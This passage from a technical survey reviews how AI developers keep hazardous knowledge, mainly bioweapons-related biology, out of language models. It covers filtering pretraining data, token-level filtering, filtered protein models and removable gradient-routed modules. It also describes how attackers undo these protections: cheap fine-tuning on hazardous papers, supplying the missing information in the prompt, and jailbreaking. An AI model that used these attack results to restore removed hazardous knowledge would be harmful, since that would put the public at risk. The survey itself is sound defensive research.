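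The protection is also reversible, because, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker could merge the added layers back into the originals. They also prove a more general limit that applies even to better hidden versions. If the largest singular value in any of a model's $n$ layers is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers. Making the model four times as deep, for example, would reduce a value of 10,000 to 10. The attacker's work grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and the researchers conclude that lasting protection will have to come from something other than slower convergence.

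The proof doesn't show that an attacker can restore fully removed knowledge with little training, since a model that trains at normal speed still needs a source from which to learn the subject. Casper and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply. UNDO's results with Korean and multiplication are some evidence against this, but they come from models with at most 300 million parameters, and the strongest versions needed additional computation equal to most of what pretraining used.

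## Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data

Researchers have kept small models from learning about a hazardous subject by removing text about it before pretraining, with almost no change in the models' general test scores. The models also relearn the subject more slowly than models treated with unlearning. Most of the capability they lose seems to be in neighbouring fields, which have been tested less thoroughly. Filtering works better against harmful knowledge than against harmful behaviour, and an attacker who already has suitable data needs few other resources to reverse it.

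### Choosing what to remove

To filter pretraining data, a developer scores each document for how likely it is to be hazardous, removes documents that score above a chosen threshold, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. The developer usually replaces the removed documents with other text so that the model gets as much training as it would have without filtering.

Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. However, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that no company had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues mention one case in which OpenAI's researchers found a filter ineffective for gpt-oss, a model with public weights. The useful evidence therefore comes from research experiments.

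Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Precision is the share of removed documents that really are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{H_{\text{removed}}}{H_{\text{removed}}+B_{\text{removed}}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{H_{\text{removed}}}{H_{\text{removed}}+H_{\text{kept}}}$$

Here $H$ counts hazardous documents and $B$ counts harmless ones. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. If recall is too low, the model still learns the hazardous subject, so the intended loss is incomplete. If precision is too low, the filter also removes harmless text, which can cause adjacent or general loss.

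O'Brien and colleagues started with a simple blocklist. They had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats, and kept 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. Some terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", are fairly ordinary, so the filter also flags many harmless medical documents. On a test set, its recall was 98 percent and its precision was 44 percent.

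The blocklist flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. At 44 percent precision, 56 percent of those would be harmless, or about 4.7 percent of the whole dataset. But the real figure is probably higher, because about 36 percent of the documents in the test set were hazardous, far more than on the web. When the researchers had a language model label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, it judged only 11 percent of them hazardous. For every 100,000 pretraining documents, the two estimates give:

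| Documents removed | At 44 percent precision | At 11 percent precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 3,710 | 960 |
| Harmless | 4,710 | 7,460 |

By the second estimate, the blocklist removes nearly eight harmless documents for every hazardous one. Applied to the full dataset of 410 million documents, it would remove about 31 million harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues added a second stage, a small classifier trained to read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. They set its threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removed any flagged document that the classifier gave more than about a 1 percent chance of being hazardous. With this second stage, the filter removed 5.0 percent of the documents in the midtraining data instead of 9.4 percent. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

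### Models that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the "strong filter" model, they removed everything the blocklist flagged at both stages. For the "weak filter" model, they removed everything flagged in pretraining, but in midtraining they used the classifier to keep flagged documents that it cleared. They repeated some text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

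Part of WMDP's biology test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either version.

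| Test (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, harder questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

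The intended loss of hazardous knowledge was large. With the answer options hidden, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weak-filter models by about 2 points each and left the gap between them unchanged, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the lower scores when the options were shown.

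Filtering caused almost no loss of general capability. The weak-filter model averaged 57.9 on the four general tests, compared with 56.1 for the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA. LAMBADA scores seem unstable, since the same multiple-choice practice raised them by 8 to 10 points in both models.

It is harder to judge whether filtering also removes harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, which could reflect a slight decline in every subject or a severe one in biology. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 24-point fall in each of the four biology subjects would produce that drop. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, but they claim only that abilities outside biology did not decline. They also left virology and medical genetics out of the biology measure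 because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. That is a reasonable way to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge, but a student or doctor would be most likely to notice a loss in virology.

The models were weak for their size. Even the unfiltered one scored 52.8 percent on the full WMDP biology test, compared with 72.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A stronger model would learn more biology from unfiltered data, and these results can't show how much of that knowledge it would still learn after filtering.

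### How long the ignorance lasts

To test how well the models resisted relearning, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on papers about biological threats for 10,000 updates, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences the researchers knew of. They were also much less prone to accidental relearning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' hazard scores.

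The 10,000-update figure applies to only one kind of attack, though. Rosati and colleagues attacked a filtered model that withstood only 126 updates. Their WMDP score may be based partly on questions that a model can guess, but the result still makes it hard to treat 10,000 updates as a minimum.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 updates isn't very much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. An attacker who doesn't already have the data could spend far more getting it. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect than these fairly harmless papers.

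An attacker also does not need to retrain a filtered model if the prompt can supply the answer. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. They had kept their general reading ability, so they could use hazardous information that they had never learned.

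Circuit breakers help here because they disrupt the model's processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to the filtered models, the models could no longer make good use of the abstracts. They also better resisted attacks that put example answers in the prompt and attacks that altered the hidden states directly. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

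Adding false information was less successful. The researchers had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with false details and mixed the results into the midtraining data. This slowed relearning slightly on one test but often raised the filtered models' hazard scores. The researchers suspect that training even on false biology taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied information could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could let only trusted users' models search a database of sensitive biology. A vaccine researcher would then recover much of the knowledge lost in adjacent areas, and perhaps some of what the filter was meant to remove, without the company training a second model.

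### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored documents with a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. They then pretrained one model on unfiltered data and another on filtered data, drawing the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of documents.

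Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The researchers call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 percent that guessing would give:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 0.33$$

Filtering lowered the Anthropic model's score by only 2.9 points, but that was about a third of its above-chance score, and so about a third of the hazardous knowledge the test could detect. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score. If those are standard errors, the 33 percent reduction has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50 percent of the above-chance score on their harder questions and 84 percent when the answer options were hidden. The unfiltered Anthropic model knew little to begin with, so its results are limited evidence of what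 filtering would do to a stronger model.

At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, science, maths, code or prose. More aggressive filtering mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, which are closely related to the hazardous material. Because they chose the threshold after comparing results at several, the trade-off would probably look slightly worse on a fresh set of tests.

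They also found that a classifier's score can be a poor predictor of how well it filters. On documents written by a language model, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small classifier scored 0.94. (F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.) But when the researchers used Claude to double-check the small classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They think this may be because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

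### Removing words instead of documents

One cause of low precision is that hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Suppose 100 articles of 1,000 words each contain a single 30-word hazardous passage. A document filter has to delete all 100,000 words to remove the 3,000 hazardous ones. A word-level filter with 90 percent precision would delete about 3,300 words to remove the same 3,000.

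Short passages in the training data matter. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages, so they tested filters that remove individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. This is a fairly direct test of whether filtering out one subject also harms a model's knowledge of related ones.

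The filter works in three steps:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to find tokens that activate medical features, and use these to label a sample of text.
2. Train a small classifier on the labels. It reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" could refer to a disease or to a computer program.
3. During pretraining, either leave medical tokens in the text but don't train the model to predict them (loss masking), or also replace them with a special placeholder (removal).

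The researchers first compared token and document filters in models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, models trained with the token filter predicted biology papers better than those trained with the document filter.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much training each filter had in effect undone. If the filtered model used computation $C_{\text{filtered}}$, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_{\text{match}}$ to predict medical text equally well, the slowdown is

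$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{match}}}$$

For the largest model, document filtering slowed learning to predict medical papers by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. The model trained with token removal predicted these papers about as well as an unfiltered model with less than 1/7,000 of the training. The slowdown grew with model size.

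Measuring the effect of filtering by how well a model predicts text may exaggerate it, because token filtering stops the model from practising that skill on the filtered tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exams. After either kind of filtering, the models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly lowered their biology scores, but had no effect on other science subjects or on non-science subjects. On open-ended medical questions, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, while document filtering did less damage.

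Token filtering was also more durable. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, the unlearning method. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many. RMU's disadvantage increased with model size.

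The low figure for document filtering is surprising because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted attack much longer than models with circuit breakers. But Rathi and Radford removed a different subject from smaller models, used a different unlearning method, and measured recovery by prediction error instead of exam scores. The size of filtering's advantage evidently depends on such choices.

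Everything also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately reversed some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier by removing almost everything medical, but then the model gets worse at other subjects as well. (Some methods that confine hazardous knowledge to removable parts of a model are designed to tolerate labelling errors.)

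### Whether models need bad data to behave well

Some researchers think removing harmful text can make a model harder to control. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model trained on toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. O'Brien and colleagues report that, in two studies of filtering toxic and harmful text, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than those trained on unfiltered data.

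O'Brien and colleagues compared a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The two had about the same general capability, but the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers and was considerably easier to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

Their explanation is that filtering can prevent a model from knowing something, but not from behaving in a certain way. A model needs precise facts that appear in few documents to explain how to modify a virus, but it needs no special facts to be rude or to try to answer a harmful question. The explanation fits the results so far, although the experiment on behaviour used much smaller models than the one on knowledge.

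Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that removing knowledge needn't make refusals harder to teach. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in over-refusal. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

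The researchers think the task was easy for the token-removal model because it only had to recognise words it had rarely or never been trained on. If so, the model can't make finer distinctions, and its hidden states were indeed worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted the model to discuss strokes but not epidemics might have trouble. Recognising toxicity is different because toxic sentences consist mostly of ordinary words.

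Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. That could make it hard to avoid losing harmless knowledge related to the hazardous material. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

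### Filtered protein models

Protein language models read sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. These models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of two prominent biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, therefore left many viral sequences out of the training data.

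One study tested filtering by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 percent of the data. The filtered models became worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The larger filtered models also became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. As with token filtering, the effect grew with model size.

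However, the intended loss was uneven. In the largest model, most of the decline in predicting mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. There was almost no decline for the family that includes influenza, a difference that an average over all viruses would hide.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all of the performance lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that the computing would cost $47 to $79 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker could easily get the data. In a medium-sized model, fine-tuning made non-viral predictions slightly worse but improved viral predictions by much more.

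Larger models needed more tokens to recover because filtering had set them further back. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for text models, where recovery took a smaller share of the original training as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so their trend is uncertain, but resistance to relearning may not scale the same way for every kind of data.

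### Rebuilding knowledge from harmless text

Even a filter that catches every hazardous document might leave behind facts that a model could combine into hazardous knowledge. For example, if one document says that a key opens the red door and another says that the red door leads to the vault, a model trained on both may work out how to get into the vault, though neither document explains it. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can make such inferences from scattered training data, but say that nobody yet knows whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way in practice.

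Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone. This closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations, and 33 percent on a separate set of tests. Data that the filter allowed could therefore restore some of what it had suppressed. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still lagged behind it.

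O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models may also have rebuilt some of the missing knowledge from general biology. They scored about 35 percent on the harder multiple-choice questions, 10 points above chance. But they may just have been good at eliminating bad options, and their near-chance scores when the options were hidden make this explanation more likely.

If harmless biology does supply some of the missing knowledge, a developer can reduce the hazard further only by removing some of that biology too. Choosing a filter would then partly mean deciding how much knowledge of harmless biology to give up.

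### When there is more computing power than text

In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Anthropic, the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered ones. A developer who has already used most of the available text can't easily replace what a filter removes. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this situation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, though their filters removed low-quality text rather than hazardous text.

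In one study, researchers took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the tokens. The filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. But after enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted new text better if they were trained on the unfiltered text. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

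Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl they studied, unfiltered text might become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 30 million times as much computation as O'Brien and colleagues used for one model. A hazard filter also removes much less than a quality filter does; the blocklist removes about 8 percent of documents. It should therefore reduce general capability less, but may still reduce it somewhat if nothing replaces the harmless text it removes.

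Their result also makes recall more important. If a large model can learn from scrambled documents, it can presumably learn from the few hazardous ones that a filter misses. If the blocklist's 98 percent recall holds on web text and about 1 percent of documents are hazardous, about 70,000 hazardous documents would remain among the 410 million. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of missed examples. So far, though, filtering has become more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters for text and 3 billion for proteins.

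## Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parts of the model

A developer can also update only a small set of designated weights when training a model on hazardous text, then delete those weights. In small models, this removes knowledge of a subject about as thoroughly as filtering the pretraining data, often with little loss of general capability. The developer can also keep a version with those weights for users who need that knowledge.

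### One training step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the general method. All the weights help the model predict hazardous text, but the training algorithm blocks the updates that this text would make to the general weights. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g-m\,\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathcal{L},\qquad \theta_r\leftarrow\theta_r-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_r}\mathcal{L}$$

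where $\theta_g$ stands for the general weights, $\theta_r$ for the removable weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ for the prediction error. The mask $m$ is 0 for text labelled as hazardous and 1 for other text.

As an invented example, suppose the correct prediction in a virology document requires an output of 1. The general weights contribute 0.4, based on ordinary science, and the removable weights contribute nothing yet. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.5. One training step on the document then works as follows:

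1. The model predicts with all its weights. The output is 0.4, so the error is 0.6.
2. The algorithm computes the updates, which would raise each contribution by 0.3.
3. It applies the update to the removable weights and discards the other.

| | General weights | Removable weights | Output | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One ordinary step | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
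| One routed step | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Many routed steps | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Later versions of the method usually switch off the removable weights when the model trains on a general document. The model then predicts with only the general weights, and training updates only those weights, so the model learns to work without the part that the developer will delete.

An early experiment suggests why this practice matters. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, probably because the model also used them for ordinary text. The researchers then briefly trained the model on web text and two of the biology documents. This repaired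 most of the general damage but also much of the damage to biology, leaving the error 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on biology.

### Absorption

When labels are incomplete, routing hazardous text has an advantage over filtering it out, because unlabeled hazardous text still tends to train the removable weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's hidden states, and the model came to use the same number for "Sacramento" and "Oregon".

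They think absorption happens because the removable weights already help predict the unlabelled text, which leaves less for the general weights to learn. In the invented example, suppose the removable weights are at 0.5 and the general weights are at 0.4 when an unlabelled virology document arrives. The output is 0.9, so the error is only 0.1, and the general weights move to 0.45. If a filter had removed all the labelled documents but missed this one, the error would be 0.6 and the general weights would move to 0.7.

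*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured absorption with selective gradient masking (SGTM), a variant of the method. The original method blocks gradients as they pass backwards through chosen layers, which also changes the updates to earlier layers. SGTM instead computes every gradient normally, then discards those for the general weights.

The researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same prediction error:

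$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model with 64 million parameters saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After its removable part was deleted, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second number as a percentage of the first, in this case 0.7 percent. A filter's leakage is always 100 percent by this definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

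These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises its prediction error even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results but not in their leakage estimates. However, they also measured the updates that unlabelled Spanish text would cause, and most of the change was in the removable weights, which supports absorption.

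SGTM's resistance to labelling errors came with some loss of general ability. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. But its English was only about as good as a model trained with a filter that caught 99 percent of the Spanish had reached 80 percent of the way through training. When labels catch all the Spanish, filtering removes it just as well, so SGTM is mainly useful when labels miss some of the hazardous text.

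### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM with the errors of a real classifier. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads (components that combine information from different words) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. The training rules were:

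| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Removable |
| A random tenth of the rest | General | General |
| Everything else | All | All |

For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. They plotted each model's error on biology against its error on other subjects at regular points in training. At the same error on other subjects, the SGTM model had a higher error on biology than either filtered model, so it had the better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping the rest.

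This comparison leaves out how much training each model needed to reach that point, so the researchers also calculated a computation penalty for the finished models. A penalty of 38 percent means that an ordinary model would have reached the same error with 38 percent less computation.

| Subject | Narrow filter (%) | Broad filter (%) | SGTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher means more removed) | 95 | 96 | 99 |
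| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

SGTM's general loss was small, equivalent to about 5 percent of the computation. The gap was about 14 percent when SGTM was compared with the narrow filter, because the filtered models used the same amount of computation on fewer subjects and so gained general knowledge. SGTM's loss in neighbouring subjects was much larger than the narrow filter's, at 38 percent compared with 7. The broad filter did even more harm to those subjects and still removed less biology than SGTM.

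SGTM greatly improved on the original form of gradient routing. After full training with the original method, a model was about as good at biology and other subjects as the narrowly filtered model had been after a fifth of its training.

The removal was also about as durable as filtering. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 50 updates after RMU, 325 after narrow filtering, and 350 after either SGTM or broad filtering. The 350 updates used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original dataset.

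A generally worse model might also take longer to recover, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models from earlier in training, whose general ability was similar to the SGTM model's. The SGTM model still took about as long to recover as the narrowly filtered one. The SGTM model's error on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

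The default version of SGTM would be a poor choice for a company that wanted to offer biology knowledge to trusted users. Even before deletion, its model had an 85 percent penalty on biology, because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. A looser version used more removable units and let biology text update some shared weights. This lowered the biology penalty to 30 percent before deletion, and it was still 88 percent afterward.

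### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for keeping hazardous knowledge available to some users. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a module made up of a small group of extra units in every layer. The developer can switch each module on or off after training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that uses a version with virology switched on, while a separate version leaves it out.

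The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens in each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. On virology documents, for example, the model used its general weights and a virology module to make predictions. Every batch of these documents updated the module, but only half the batches also updated the general weights. On general text, the model normally used the general weights alone, but a fifth of the time the researchers also switched on a random module so that the model learned to work with modules present.

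Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same prediction error. A ratio of 0.62 means the model performs like an ordinary one trained with 38 percent less compute. By this measure, the 800-million-parameter GRAM model roughly matched models trained separately on filtered data, whether tested on general text, enabled subjects or disabled subjects. GRAM produced five versions from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

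Their exact figures for a smaller model, trained on children's stories with four removable topics, show a similar pattern:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. Fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal, but GRAM's resisted it about as well as filtering did. This attack was mild, using only 128 passages per topic. The attack on the larger model used about 500,000 tokens per subject, far fewer than the 92 million that Shilov and colleagues needed to restore biology knowledge.

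The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from varying how often text on the removable topics updates the general weights. When it never did, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Stricter separation therefore removed more of the targeted knowledge but made the model somewhat worse at everything it was supposed to keep.

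Four modules that can each be on or off allow $2^4=16$ versions of one model. Roland and colleagues tested six of these: one with every module off, four with a single module on, and one with all four on. Virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, even though the model had never trained with all four on. The other ten would probably work too, but the researchers don't report results for them.

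### Low-rank modules on a filtered model

A developer could make hazardous knowledge removable more simply by training a model on filtered data, freezing it, and training a separate low-rank module on each hazardous subject. Roland and colleagues compared this method with GRAM, using the same amount of computation for each. In the 800-million-parameter models, the two methods performed about equally well on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. The small amount of text per subject may have favoured low-rank modules, which might not have the capacity to learn much more.

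GRAM did better than low-rank modules when several modules were on at once. Switching on all four low-rank modules made the model worse in every category, perhaps because each had learned to modify the frozen model on its own. The shape of the modules probably doesn't explain the difference, since replacing GRAM's modules with low-rank ones had little effect in a test with 100-million-parameter models. Changing the training procedure had a larger effect.

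GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In tests on models with 400 million parameters, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with every module active, while the other methods treated it as general text. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and low-rank modules. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99.

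This is good evidence for absorption, but the missing labels were random. A real classifier might miss every document of a certain kind, such as hazardous advice in informal language, leaving the module no similar examples to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open question.

### Larger models and absolute ability

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM, low-rank modules and filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell and fine-tuning restored less of the lost performance. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language from virology papers, while larger ones also learn virology itself, which general text can't replace.

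Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects, including virology, even though the ratio falls. A model could be far behind its unrestricted version and still have enough knowledge to be dangerous. The attacks also used the same amount of text at every model size, which was a smaller share of what a larger model would need to catch up.

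The evidence is weakest for the largest models, since the researchers trained each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients, which strengthened the module's training. They expect a better-tuned run to match filtering.

### Limits of deletion

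Most of these results measure prediction error. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful scores, and Roland and colleagues didn't test whether deletion stops a model from giving useful help with a dangerous task. None of the experiments used a frontier model, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its production models. It is also unknown whether instruction tuning or RLHF would weaken the separation. For example, some virology knowledge might end up in a model's general weights if the model were trained to answer virology questions with the module on.

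Researchers have since used gradient routing in larger models, but to remove unintended behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds removable modules to frozen pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters. These modules can confine behaviour the model learns in later training, but not hazardous knowledge already in the frozen weights.

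Moving existing knowledge into removable parts is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their component networks, called experts, for each token. With gradient masking alone, a model still scored 68.4 percent on WMDP after the researchers deleted the experts meant to hold the hazardous knowledge. Masking stops the original experts from learning more, but it doesn't remove the knowledge they already contain. The full method adds two techniques for moving that knowledge and a clean-up stage after deletion.

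Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained with SGTM, like one trained on filtered data, could still use hazardous information in its prompt. In a LessWrong discussion of GRAM, one participant asked whether removal would still help if future models could work out the missing knowledge. Someone replied that it would, because an attacker would have to supply a lot of virology text, and a company hosting the model could watch for that. Such monitoring isn't possible once the weights are public.

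Knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses remains the hardest capability to preserve. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing might remove less of the harmless knowledge for the same reduction in hazard, not that it avoids this loss. Separate versions of the model let a vetted vaccine researcher keep the virology module, but a student without special access would still lose whatever harmless virology it contains.

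## Teaching safety in the pretraining text itself

A developer can also keep unsafe text in the training data and attach a safety signal to it, such as a label, a refusal or an explanation of the harm. Models pretrained this way have lost almost nothing on general tests, but most were too small to do well on those tests. Two studies disagree about whether the protection survives harmless fine-tuning, and harmful fine-tuning removed it.

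### Labels for good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version of this idea called conditional training. They used a classifier to score every sentence of the training text for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. The model learns to predict the labels and the text together, by maximising

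$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n)$$

where $x^i$ is a sentence and $c^i$ is its label. To get civil text from the finished model, the user starts it off with the good token.

An ordinary model learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

$$p(x)=p(\text{good})\,p(x\mid\text{good})+p(\text{bad})\,p(x\mid\text{bad})$$

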